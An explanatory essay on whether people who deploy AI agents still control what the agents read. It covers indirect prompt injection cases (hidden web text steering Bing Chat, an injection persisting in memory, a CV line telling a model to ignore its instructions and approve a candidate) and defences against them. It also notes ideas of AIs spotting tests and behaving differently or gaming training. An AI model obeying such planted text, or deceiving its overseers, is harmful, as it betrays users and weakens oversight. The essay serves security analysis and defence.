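# Do the operators of AI agents still control what their agents see?

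## The claim that principals control everything an AI sees

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and receiving the result as new text until it has finished its task. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. An agent's principals are the people and organisations it acts for: the developer who built the model, the business that deploys it in a product, and the user who gives it a task. In 2023 some researchers who are optimistic about AI argued that people control everything an AI perceives, an advantage no employer has over staff. That claim is harder to maintain for agents that browse the web and read email, because strangers write much of what they see.

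A language model's only information is what it learned in training, which is stored in billions of numbers called weights, and its context, which is the text and sometimes images it processes to produce its next words. Everything in the context is input. A tool is ordinary software that the model can use, such as a search engine, a mail program or a payment service. The model writes a request in an agreed form, and the software around the model carries it out and adds the reply, called the tool output, to the context.

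Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to pay the month's invoices. The context starts with instructions from the developer and from the business that sells the product, followed by the owner's request. The agent then retrieves a list of unread emails and the full text of one message, and both are added to the context. By the time it makes a payment, most of the text in the context may have come from suppliers, newsletters and anyone else who knows the firm's email address. None of these senders is a principal, so what they wrote is outside content, meaning input that someone other than a principal wrote or can alter. Web pages are also outside content, as is a note in the agent's stored memory if the agent copied it from such a page.

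### What the optimists claimed

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, made the claim in 2023 during a debate over whether governments should pause AI development. He divided the ways of controlling a human or machine into prompting, training and direct intervention in cognition. He defined prompting as influencing another's surroundings to influence their actions, which includes offers of trade, threats, arguments and emotional appeals. He argued that prompting works better on AIs than on people because "we have complete control over an AI's sensory environment". He said we can also try many prompts without the AI knowing, and can often use a model's internals to search for the wording that will most convince that model. He added that nobody faces consequences for lying to an AI or threatening it, so prompt writers can explore tricks that would be risky to try on a person.

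Later that year Pope and another researcher, Nora Belrose, published "AI is easy to control", an essay that put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quoted its version of the claim, which is that people have "full control" over an AI's "sensory environment", whether that consists of text, images or something else. Byrnes, who works on AI safety and is much more pessimistic, doubted that this control mattered much. Belrose replied in a comment on the post that Byrnes had not disputed that people have it. People have "full sensory control" over AIs but not over one another, and it seemed obvious to Belrose that this matters a great deal.

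The "we" in these sentences covers a laboratory training a model, a researcher testing it and a company selling it to the public. They do not all have the same control over what the model sees. In 2023 this difference was easy to overlook because the typical product was a chatbot, and its user typed most of what it saw.

### What an employer would gain from it

Economists have long used "principal" and "agent" for any relationship in which one party delegates work to another whose interests differ. Much of the difficulty arises because the principal cannot see everything the agent does. An employer who could watch an employee all day could write a contract that penalises shirking. Employers cannot watch that closely, so they bear losses from work that serves the employee's ends instead of theirs, or pay to prevent those losses.

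A principal who controlled everything an AI saw would have two advantages over an ordinary employer. First, the principal would know that no rival had made the AI an offer, whereas a firm's bookkeeper takes calls from rivals, hears gossip and opens letters from swindlers. Second, the principal could secretly test many versions of a message. A firm could stage a bribe to find out whether its bookkeeper would take one, but in a second trial the bookkeeper would remember the first and might have guessed its purpose. As Pope pointed out, a researcher can restore an AI to exactly its original state after each experiment, so that one experiment doesn't interfere with the next. A tester could therefore offer the AI a thousand different bribes without it remembering any of the earlier ones.

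The results also apply to every copy of the AI. Pope gave the example of a process that costs $50 million and produces one perfectly controlled worker. Nobody would pay that for one human, but it would be a bargain for an AI. Belrose thought the experiments were so valuable that people would be in a better position with AIs than with humans even if they could control AIs only through prompts.

Something close to the optimists' premise also appears in economic theory. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, wrote that a deployed AI has a limited view of the world, one that "typically consists only of communications with its user". In their model each person *i* exchanges messages with an AI, producing a transcript τᵢ, and then takes an action. The person's payoff is

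uᵢ(a, ω) − cᵢ(τᵢ),

where a lists everyone's actions, ω is the state of the world and cᵢ is the cost of the conversation. The AI's payoff is vᵢ(τᵢ, ω). It depends on what the two parties wrote and on how the world stands, and does not depend directly on what happens afterwards. That is the work the sentence about the limited view does in the paper. A human consultant may want a project to succeed because success would look good on a résumé, whereas the AI in the model never learns how the project turned out.

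In context, the sentence is a modelling choice, not evidence about products. Immorlica and colleagues set out to describe AI consultants, which give advice while the user keeps the power to take or veto every consequential action. They allow that an AI's information may come from external sources, and their list of extensions to the model includes AIs that deal directly with other people and AIs that fetch outside data. The basic version would need extending to cover the invoice agent, because the agent's transcript has a third writer, the sender of the email, whose payoff the equations don't include.

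An AI's objectives can conflict with the user's interests even when nobody else can write in the transcript. In one example, the AI knows the features of two products and is rewarded for seeming helpful during the conversation. It may then dwell on whatever is surprising about a product, and a rational user can gain nothing from the advice even though all of it is accurate. So a principal who keeps everyone else out of the transcript removes one source of trouble but still has to deal with the AI's own objectives.

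### Three senses of control, in three settings

"Control over inputs" can mean that the principal chooses what the agent will see, keeps a record of exactly what it saw, or limits how much any outside content can make it do.

A principal can choose an agent's inputs, record them, or restrict its actions, and can do any of these without the others. An owner who gives an agent access to the firm's mailbox no longer chooses its inputs, but the software can still keep a copy of every message the agent opens. The owner can also restrict payments to suppliers already on file, so that the agent cannot send money to a new account, however persuasive an email is. Recording would not stop a bad payment, but it would allow a test that no firm can run on a human bookkeeper. The owner could rerun the agent from the same starting point on the same messages, removing one at a time to find the one that made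 the difference.

What a principal can expect also depends on the stage in a model's life.

| Setting | Choosing inputs | Recording inputs | Limiting influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer selects the data, though strangers wrote much of it | The developer can store and search the data | The developer can change the weights in response to bad behaviour |
| Testing | The tester can write or copy every page and message | The tester can log and rerun every case | The tester can keep the agent away from real accounts and real people |
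| Deployment | Principals write the instructions and requests; for agents, outsiders write much of the rest | The deployer can do this by keeping logs | This depends on how the deployer builds the product |

Belrose's argument draws mostly on the top row. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, contrasted brains, of which scanners and electrodes reveal very little, with artificial neural networks, whose every weight a developer can read and rewrite. Belrose called such networks white boxes for this reason. Developers exploit the access through gradient descent. They choose a measure of error L, compute for each weight the direction of change that would reduce it, move all the weights θ a small step η that way, and repeat many times:

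θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

No parent or teacher can do anything like this to a child. Belrose argues that gradient descent is also almost impossible to trick, because it involves every part of the model's computation. If a model were secretly planning murder, the circuitry for the plan would not improve the model's score, so gradient descent would tend to remove it.

When Byrnes objected that future AIs might work quite differently from language models, Belrose replied that the argument would still hold for a very wide range of designs, as long as developers aligned them by white-box optimisation and did not resort to incentives or prompts. This version of the argument requires developers to choose the AI's inputs during training, and to choose and record them during testing, but not to choose what it sees in deployment. It also requires that the good behaviour they produced and checked on their own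 inputs carry over to inputs from other people.

Outside content threatens that argument without changing the language model's weights. Gradient descent lowers the average error over examples the developer chose, which combine text from the principals with text from strangers. A low average doesn't limit the largest error, and a stranger who writes to the agent can look for the message that causes it. If an agent handles 9,999 out of 10,000 invoices correctly, a fraudster will look for the kind it gets wrong and send that.

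Belrose had in effect accepted that such cases will occur. Belrose argued that critics who cite manipulated models as evidence of poor alignment confuse alignment with adversarial robustness, which is resistance to people who are trying to cause a failure. On this view, an assistant that tries as hard as possible to do what its employer wants is aligned, even if a clever liar can mislead it, since even the best humans can be manipulated. Too much resistance might do harm by teaching a model to treat its own users as adversaries. Belrose's example was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which had told a user that its rules mattered more than not harming that user.

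The distinction is sound, but the firm's owner still has a problem, because a well-meaning assistant that believes what it reads is safe only to the extent that someone controls who can write to it or what it can do in response. Pope's sentence about prompting is even more open to this objection, because prompting governs what an AI does now, in whatever setting it is working. Principals would have "complete" control in deployment only if they chose all of the agent's inputs or limited the influence of the ones they did not choose.

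### The objections of 2023

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, came closest to distinguishing control in the laboratory from control after release. In a comment under Byrnes's post, he agreed that developers have better control over an AI's training environment and inputs than anyone has over a human's. He worried about AIs much smarter than the smartest people, which developers align in a controlled laboratory and then release into the world, where many of their interactions are hard to monitor and some are with other AIs. He took the sentence about the sensory environment to refer to language models not much smarter than people, and said he too was very optimistic about those.

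Marks's scenario combines two conditions that can occur separately. An agent with a browser and a mailbox is already out in the world at large, however intelligent it is, and it reads much that its principals did not choose. The part of his objection about inputs therefore applies to ordinary products. His other concern, that AIs may deceive their overseers, is a separate matter that control over outside content would not settle.

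Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher in the same thread, distinguished alignment from a weaker kind of control, in which developers monitor and audit an AI so that it cannot cause a catastrophe even if it wants to. This resembles limiting influence, except that developers are containing the AI's own aims rather than a stranger's text. Greenblatt thought such control very useful, but doubted that it could support one of the optimists' larger claims, that each generation of controllable AIs will help control the next, indefinitely. If every AI smarter than a human were waiting for a task too hard for humans to oversee, the safeguards would work until that task and then fail.

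Byrnes gave another reason to doubt the value of sensory control. A person can lie in bed, think about string theory, and work out something important with no new input. An AI that could do the same might arrive at plans that no principal showed it. Belrose replied that people can interrupt an AI's reasoning whenever they like, make it explain itself in human language, or roll it back to an earlier state. These powers are real, but they act on the AI's reasoning and saved states, and choosing its inputs adds nothing to them. Byrnes's objection to relying on sensory control alone therefore still holds.

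Byrnes's other objection was that the AI he expects in future would, like a brain, change its own weights as it works. The results of any experiment on it would come into question as soon as it did anything new, such as reading the morning newspaper. Belrose replied that the experiments could include that learning and test how the AI changes in different environments. Kaj Sotala, also in the comments, thought the objection too strong. He said that someone who had watched him for a year, with access to his thoughts and the ability to reset his memory, would still predict his behavior accurately after he had read a newspaper. Byrnes replied that the fair comparison is with change over years. He argued that businesses will want generalists that learn whatever a job demands, much as a start-up founder has to learn dozens of trades, and that no standard test can cover every niche in which such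 an AI ends up.

Byrnes says today's language models are different, because reading does not change their weights. But agents that keep memories still have a mild form of the problem. An agent that saves notes from the web pages it visits will begin next month's task with a context that no tester saw, even though its weights have not changed. The principal can partly apply Belrose's remedy here by reading the notes, deleting them, and testing the agent with and without them, provided somebody keeps a record.

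Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long pessimistic about AI, questioned principals' control even in testing, where it looks most complete. Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, did not expect interventions on an AI's senses to work very far, because an AI has many ways to tell real options from simulated ones. He suggested that readers imagine how they would tell the difference in the AI's place. Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, similarly argued that nobody will trick a smart enough AI, with goals different enough from people's, into mistaking a simulation for the real world in which it could finally take over. Samin also rejected Belrose's account of gradient descent. He argued that an AI with alien goals that knows it must score well in training will do so, and that gradient descent will then improve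 its ability to score without changing its goals.

This contradicts Pope's claim that people can try prompts on an AI without its knowing. Choosing every word of a test does little good if the model recognises the test and behaves differently, because even complete records will then show the wrong behaviour. Neither side offered any measurements in these exchanges. Soares said that he had only skimmed the optimists' essay, and Pope, in an irritated reply, accused him of misreading what it said about white boxes and about values. Pope did not address whether a model can tell tests from reality. Agents are also hard to test in practice, because a convincing test has to imitate the full variety of other people's emails and websites, including ones that hostile strangers have yet to write.

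### Jailbreaks, and what changes when a stranger writes the prompt

Pope did discuss one objection at some length, which was that jailbreaks seemed to many people to prove that developers had lost control of their models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it not to do, and by 2023 users were sharing them in numbered versions. Pope replied that a model typically behaves according to whichever control technique someone applied to it last. The developer trains it to refuse, a user finds a prompt that gets around this training, and the developer trains it again. He compared this to a game of ping-pong, which would not lead someone watching to conclude that the ball has an intrinsic tendency to turn round in mid-air. In his view, the models remain under control the whole time, "just by different people at different times".

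Marks was not persuaded. The developer had wanted a model that would never produce racist remarks, whatever anyone typed, and a little pressure was enough to get some. Marks thought the developer had failed at alignment and the attacker had succeeded. Pope was asking whether anybody steers the model, and his answer is a good reply to people who fear an AI that nobody steers. Marks wanted to know whether the developer steers it. An employer would side with Marks, because a bookkeeper who obeys whoever spoke last is highly controllable but can't be trusted with the job.

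A reader who defended the optimists in that thread linked to a piece by Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar. *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* argues that alignment training succeeds when it keeps chatbots from abusing unsuspecting users. It shouldn't be expected to stop determined adversaries, who can pay someone to remove it from an openly available model. When a user tricks a plain chatbot into producing something offensive, the failure is about as serious as a lapse in content moderation on social media. Up to this point, the argument supports Pope.

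Narayanan and colleagues make an exception, though, for models connected to personal data. They think these should be compared to software security, where a single failure can do irreversible damage. Their example is Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which was linked to Gmail and Google Docs. If an attacker sends the user an email containing instructions, the model may follow them when it processes the email and give away the user's data. Text that makes a model follow instructions its principals did not give is called prompt injection, and the injection is indirect when the text arrives in outside content such as an email. They call it extremely dubious to rely on model alignment as the main defence in such products.

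In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who is a principal and knows what is going on. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a stranger, and the user may not know that an attack is under way. Pope's description still fits the stranger's case word for word, so Pope concedes a good deal. If models follow the technique applied last, an agent is vulnerable because its loop adds tool outputs after the instructions and the request. Pope also held that prompting is vastly more powerful on AIs than on humans, which in an injection gives an advantage to the stranger who writes the prompt.

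Attackers can gain the other advantages on Pope's list too. Anyone with access to a model can secretly try a thousand wordings on it, resetting it each time, before sending one to somebody else's agent. An employer could never test a bookkeeper this way. Attackers who lack the developer's access to a model's internals can search for persuasive text in the internals of a similar model. Pope himself observed that the most effective attacks on ChatGPT began on similar and much weaker models. Attackers still have no say in how the developer trains the model, what the deployer logs, or which payments the agent has permission to make.

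## Why reading outside content gives up part of that control

An agent gathers most of its own inputs, because every action adds its result to the context. After n actions, the context is

cₙ = (s, u, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ),

where s is the system instructions from the developer and the deploying business, u is the user's request, and xₖ is the result of the k-th action. The agent chooses each action from the context it has so far, and the result depends on that action and on the state of the world at that moment:

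aₖ = π(cₖ₋₁) and xₖ = f(aₖ, wₖ).

Here π is the model's way of choosing actions, wₖ is the state of the world, and f is whatever a mail server, search engine or website does with a request. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) describe agents in nearly the same way, but also list the agent's past actions in the context. They note that the results are the only part of the context that comes from outside the agent's "trust boundary".

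The principals write only s and u, and the agent selects the rest through its own searches and clicks. Even s may contain outside text, because it usually includes a description of each tool, which the tool's maker may have written. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) that these descriptions work as instructions, since an agent has to learn from them how to use the tool.

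### One task, step by step

Suppose a user types "answer my unread email and book the cheapest suitable hotel". An ordinary run might go like this.

| Step | What the agent does | What enters the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | System instructions and tool descriptions (s) | The developer, the deployer and perhaps the makers of the tools |
| Start | Nothing yet | The request (u) | The user |
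| 1 | Lists the unread mail | Two names and two subject lines | The two senders |
| 2 | Opens the first message | A proposal to meet in Leeds on 12 March | A client |
| 3 | Opens the second message | A newsletter with travel offers | A marketing firm |
| 4 | Accepts the client's proposal | A delivery receipt | The mail service |
| 5 | Searches for hotels in Leeds on 12 March | Ten results with short descriptions | Hotels and booking sites; the search engine chose and ranked them |
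| 6 | Opens the page of the cheapest hotel | A price, a description and reviews | The hotel and its past guests |
| 7 | Fills in the booking form | "To confirm, enter the code we have emailed you" | The booking site |
| 8 | Opens the newest email | The code | The booking site |

The user wrote ten words and never mentioned Leeds. The search at step 5 used the city and date from the client's email, and its results determined which hotels the agent considered. In the notation, x₂ influenced a₅, and a₅ selected x₅. The user agreed to this in a general way by asking for the task, but did not choose any of the results.

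An honest client does no harm by steering the search. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of what a hostile author could do in the same position, and introduced indirect prompt injection. They built test applications on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, with mock tools for search, email and memory. They also attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, by hiding text in pages stored on their own computers.

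Text planted in one source can determine what an agent retrieves next. In one test, hidden text instructed Bing Chat not to use *The New York Times* as a source. The chatbot then ran searches that supported the instruction and cited an article about Twitter removing the newspaper's verification badge as evidence that the paper had lost its credibility. In another test, on a mock application, a short comment hidden in a Wikipedia page about Albert Einstein made the model search for a particular keyword. That search returned a second set of instructions, which could be as long as the attacker liked because the user would never see it.

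Planted text can also affect an agent after the task ends. Greshake and colleagues got a model to save part of an injection in its long-term memory and then reset the model. It behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes on the last conversation, and then it followed the injection again. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that weeks may pass between the planting of the text and its effect, with nothing unusual to notice at either point.

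These were demonstrations in which the mock tools returned prepared content. Greshake and colleagues left measuring the attacks' success rate to later work, though they reported that their prompts often worked on the first attempt. In the same year as Pope's claim, they concluded that models in applications were no longer "stand-alone units with controlled input-output channels".

An outsider who runs a tool has a further advantage because xₖ depends on aₖ. The owner of a dishonest search engine sees the agent's query, which may contain private information about the user, before deciding what to send back. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves security results for certain agents but excludes tools of this kind because the attacker could tailor each reply to the query.

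### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Principals would lose less by letting strangers write in the context if the model could not mistake a stranger's text for an order. Ordinary software often provides such a guarantee. A language model doesn't, because of how it processes text. It breaks the whole context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token t:

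P(tₘ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₘ).

The user's request and the hotel's description are parts of this one sequence, and the same weights process both. The software around the model can insert markers to show where outside content begins and ends, but those markers are also tokens. They have an effect only because the model learned in training to treat marked text differently.

In December 2025, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, for security professionals who assumed that they had met this problem before. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A poorly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, so a visitor who types SQL can make the database run it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text to the database separately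 from the command, as a value to store or look up, so the database can't run it as a command, whatever it contains.

Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection. In David C's example, a recruiter's system tells a model to judge whether a CV meets the requirements, and a candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. But the recruiter has no equivalent of a parameterised query, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train models to give priority to instructions, label the outside text or try to detect attacks. David C describes all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and outside text to a technology that has none, and concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

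He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Because he considers the model inherently confusable, he advises designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to use ordinary software to restrict what the system can do. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it should consider not using a language model for the job. He also recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. In effect, he recommends recording inputs and limiting their influence instead of trying to choose them.

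The NCSC's argument establishes that nobody can guarantee a language model will treat a stranger's text as data, because the model has no built-in boundary between data and instructions. It doesn't establish how often the model will fail. A model has no built-in boundary between French and English either, yet it rarely confuses them. The lack of a guarantee still matters, because an attacker can look for the failures.

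Pant and Lohani (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the argument into a theorem. Suppose that an ideal observer sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to guess whether a principal or an outsider wrote it. If the two sources are equally likely, a standard result in statistics gives the observer's lowest possible error rate as

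(1 − TV) / 2,

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if they never overlap. With an invented TV of 0.98, even the ideal observer is wrong 1 percent of the time. Perfect prevention is therefore impossible within the model whenever the distributions overlap. The theorem doesn't say how much they overlap in any real product, and it applies only to systems that don't enforce a separation by other means. Pant and Lohani also say that it does not make all defences equally ineffective.

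### Why some influence is unavoidable

Even a perfect boundary would leave outsiders with influence. Suppose an agent reads web pages and then books a hotel. If it books the same hotel whatever the pages contain, it is ignoring prices and locations, and its choice is no better than one made without reading them. A useful agent must therefore book different hotels after reading at least two different sets of pages. Anyone who can change the first set into the second can change the booking.

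Christodorescu and colleagues say this follows from first principles, because if a model acts on data, its later outputs "must necessarily reflect the influence of that data". They add that text can bias an agent without giving it an order. A tool's description might include examples of how to use it, and an agent that copies a misleading example will make the mistake the example's author intended.

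A hotel can try to win the booking by cutting its price, which is the influence the user wants it to have. It can also advertise a false price or put instructions to the agent in its listing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, study a seller who puts instructions in the text about its own product, the only text it controls. The seller knows nothing about the user, but a general instruction to connect the product with the user's needs is enough, because the agent knows those needs and can work out a personal sales pitch.

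For an agent to be useful, outsiders must be able to influence some of its decisions. But a hotel's page doesn't need to affect whom the agent emails or how much it pays for something else, so principals can still try to limit what the pages change.

Dongol proposes a way to distinguish leaks of private data from disclosures that are part of an agent's job. The classical standard in computer security, noninterference, would require that nothing an attacker receives from the agent depends on the user's private data. Dongol calls this too strong for a useful agent. An assistant that answers meeting requests, for example, has to disclose the user's availability to whoever asks. He instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that carries out the same plan but never obeys outside content. An attack counts as a leak only if it reveals something that no message could have made the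 reference agent reveal.

Suppose an attacker emails the assistant, telling it to send the user's calendar. If the assistant obeys, it has followed a stranger's instruction, but the attacker could have gotten the same calendar by asking for a meeting, so Dongol counts this as secure. If the attacker also gets the assistant to include a password reset code, that is a leak, because the reference agent would never send one.

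The comparison requires a plan fixed before the agent read anything untrusted. The agent in the hotel example has no such plan, since it searched for Leeds only after reading about Leeds. Dongol's theory excludes agents that choose every action as they go, because they have no reference agent to compare with. It also excludes attacks that misdirect an agent without leaking anything, such as one that makes it book the wrong hotel.

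### Whether training can teach an agent to take facts but not orders

A defender of the optimists could accept all this and reply that training will solve the problem. The model would learn to use a hotel's page as evidence about the hotel and to ignore any instructions in it. It could still compare prices, and the hidden line in the CV would not affect it.

Researchers can measure how well a model separates instructions from data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defined this separation for models that answer a single message, and gave a way to estimate it from their outputs. *ASIDE* (2025) applied the same procedure to 9,160 pairs, each containing an instruction and some data. The tester adds an unrelated instruction, called a probe, to one part or the other. A model scores well if it follows the probe when placed in the instruction and ignores the probe when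 placed in the data.

The probe is easy to classify because it has nothing to do with the task. Step 7 of the hotel task is harder. The booking site displays "To confirm, enter the code we have emailed you", and the agent has to follow this outside instruction to finish the job. An agent answering email meets many such instructions, since people mostly write to ask for something. Christodorescu and colleagues think that a rule against following any instruction in data might be too restrictive, because agents have to follow links and learn how to use unfamiliar services.

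Dhouib and colleagues found that the strict rule does cause this failure. They studied models trained to resist injections using earlier researchers' methods. In one example, a user authorised a password change and told the model to complete it without further help. The original model fetched the verification code and finished the change, but the trained model stopped and asked the user for the code. Training had repeatedly penalised the model for following planted instructions and rarely rewarded it for following legitimate ones, so it seems to have learned to avoid both.

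A better rule is that outside content may guide the task but may not change it. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) puts it in terms of authority: instructions in untrusted content "cannot independently authorize departures" from what the user and the system instructions asked for. Dhouib and colleagues train for something close to this. They keep a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and record its probabilities qᵢ for each next token as it works through a task with no attack. A second copy, the student, sees either the same text or a version with planted instructions added. Training adjusts the student's weights θ to minimise

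L(θ) = E Σᵢ D(qᵢ ‖ p_θ(· | hᵢ′)),

where hᵢ′ is the text the student has seen so far, p_θ gives its probabilities for the next token, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far these are from the teacher's. Since the legitimate guidance is present in both versions, the student has a reason to keep following it. It has to learn to behave as though the planted text weren't there.

On one benchmark, this cut the attacker's success rate from 39.5 to 1.0 percent of attacked tasks, while the model completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before. That is good evidence that training can teach much of the distinction. But Dhouib and colleagues tested only static attacks, in which the attacker writes the planted text without tailoring it to the defended model. A real attacker may keep revising the text until it works.

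Even a model that learned the rule perfectly could be misled by a false statement. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. Approval is a fact that an assistant should take into account, but separating instructions from data doesn't help it determine whether the email's claim is true.

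They prove a simple theorem about such cases. Suppose a hotel's page says that the user's employer has chosen it for staff visiting Leeds. The claim may be true, in which case the agent should book the hotel, or the hotel may have made it up. If everything the agent can observe is the same either way, it must book with the same probability p either way. Its chance of error is p if the claim is false and 1 − p if it is true. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50 percent or more, and training can't reduce one without raising the other.

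The theorem applies only when the two worlds look identical to the agent. If the agent can check the employer's travel policy, it can tell the two worlds apart and the dilemma disappears. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they haven't shown that such pairs of worlds exist in every deployment, though they expect them to become more common as agents work with less supervision. The proof doesn't use any fact about language models, so a human assistant with the same web page and no way to check with the employer would face the same choice.

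They also tested whether training against injections helps a model judge who has authorised what. The user asked only for a summary of some email, but the message suggested that the assistant send a reply. An ordinary version of Meta's Llama model sent one about half the time, while SecAlign, a version trained to resist injections, sent one more than 85 percent of the time. The system instructions allowed the assistant to act where appropriate, which may have confused a model trained for simpler situations. Still, a model can learn to resist text that looks like an attack and remain poor at judging what its user has allowed.

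### What a small risk per page adds up to

The importance of all this depends partly on how much agents read. The numbers in the following calculation are invented. Suppose that 1 web page in 100,000 carries planted text, and that the text redirects an agent 2 percent of the time when the agent reads it. The risk per page is then

0.00001 × 0.02 = 0.0000002,

or 1 in 5 million. For an agent that reads 2,000 pages a week, the probability of at least one redirection in a week is

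1 − (1 − 0.0000002)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004.

That gives each agent a 1 in 2,500 chance of going wrong each week, or about 2 percent over a year. One user might reasonably accept that risk, but a company with a million such agents should expect about 400 of them to go wrong every week.

The calculation assumes that each page is drawn independently from the web and that each piece of planted text has an independent 2 percent chance of working every time an agent reads it. The weekly total would then almost always fall between 340 and 460, so the company could budget for the losses, much as a shop budgets for theft.

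This assumption fails when agents share a model. A million agents may run on the same model, so text that works on one will probably work on many. In an extreme case, attackers plant one new text each week that has a 2 percent chance of working on every agent and otherwise works on none. About 19,800 of the million agents come across it each week. In 49 weeks out of 50, none of them are affected, and in the remaining week all 19,800 go wrong together. The average is still about 400 a week, but a company that looked only at a typical month would conclude that it had no problem. Using different models doesn't fully restore independence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that emails they had refined against one company's model worked in most cases on models from two other companies.

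The calculation also understates the risk from targeted attacks, because the figure of 1 in 100,000 is an average over the whole web. Someone who wants to redirect agents that book hotels in Leeds will plant text on pages those agents are likely to read. Greshake and colleagues suggest that attackers could use search engine optimisation to push their pages up the results, or could email the agent. If the agent reads all its user's mail, a single message has the full 2 percent chance of success, 100,000 times the risk from a random page. With fifty messages and independent chances, the probability of at least one success is about 64 percent, and an attacker who could first practise on a copy of the model would need fewer messages to reach it.

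Sharing a model across so many agents also helps the developer, who can protect every copy with one correction once somebody finds the planted text. Finding it requires a record of what the redirected agents read.

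## What deployed agents have been allowed to read since 2024

An agent's exposure to hostile pages depends on how many pages and messages its principals let it open. In early 2024 most people still used chatbots. By the autumn of 2026 several companies offered agents that work in the user's own browser, signed in to the user's accounts. Some agents also read incoming mail or start tasks without a new request.

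### From a borrowed computer to the user's browser

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a feature called computer use in October 2024. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes it as a set of tools that let Claude control a desktop and a browser. The software sends the model a screenshot, the model returns a click or some typing, and the software carries out that action and sends a new screenshot. Everything on the screen becomes input, including advertisements and pop-up messages.

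OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which worked in a browser on OpenAI's machines. A month later it released deep research, which reads web pages at length and then writes a report. Deep research read far more text written by strangers than Operator did on a typical task, but a misleading page could do little more than spoil the report, whereas Operator could place an order. In July 2025 OpenAI combined the two in ChatGPT agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent agents, describes ChatGPT agent as working in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, with a browser and a terminal for running commands.

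An agent in the user's own browser can start with access to all the user's accounts, while one on a borrowed computer can't see them until the user logs in or connects them. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, on July 9, 2025. The agent can schedule meetings, send emails, book flights and make purchases, according to *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025). Perplexity first offered Comet only to subscribers on a $200-a-month plan and some people from a waiting list, but by October 2 anyone could use it. Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome, which adds Claude to a user's existing browser, in August, and OpenAI launched a browser called Atlas in October.

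Programmers also gave agents access to code and text written by outsiders. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex reads a project's files and the output of the commands it runs. If the project is public, strangers can usually file issues, which are reports of faults or requests for features. Most projects also depend on packages, which contain other people's code and which the agent may download along with their documentation. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use Codex, notes that OpenAI designed the tool for software development but now describes it as a platform for coding and other work.

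| Date | Product | What it can read | What it can do | What needs a person's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Computer use | Anything on the connected computer's screen | Click, type and open programs | The business that builds on it decides |
| November 2024 | Model Context Protocol | Data from any connected service | Whatever the connected tools allow | The software that makes the connection decides |
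| January 2025 | Operator | Websites, in a browser that OpenAI hosts | Fill in forms and place orders | Placing an order or sending an email; the user takes over to log in or pay |
| February 2025 | Deep research | Web pages and files the user uploads | Search, analyse data and write a report | Nothing while it works |
| April 2025 | Codex | Project files and the output of commands | Edit files and run commands | Depends on the mode the user picks |
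| July 2025 | Comet | The user's web pages; mail and calendar through connectors | Send email, book and buy | Nothing once a task has begun, according to Staufer and colleagues |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Websites, uploaded files and connected accounts | Browse, run code and buy | Checkout and other sensitive steps |
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome | Pages in the user's existing browser sessions | Click and fill in forms | Buying, publishing and sharing personal data |
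| October 2025 | Atlas | The user's open tabs | Plan trips and shop | The user has to watch on some sensitive sites |
| January 2026 | OpenClaw | Chat messages, files and web pages, from the owner's computer | Run commands, send messages and act on a timer | The owner's settings decide |
| August 2026 | Claude Code in auto mode | Project files, web pages and tool outputs | Edit files and run commands | An automated check replaces most approvals |

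Most of these approvals concern actions. None of the products requires the user to approve each page or email before the model reads it, which would take about as long as reading everything oneself. The developers have therefore given up choosing most inputs and instead try to limit the influence of those inputs at a few points, such as payment. Staufer and colleagues found that three command-line agents require confirmation before editing files or running commands, while four browser agents require it only at high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. Users of the agents Comet and Browser Use had no easy way to step in until the task was finished.

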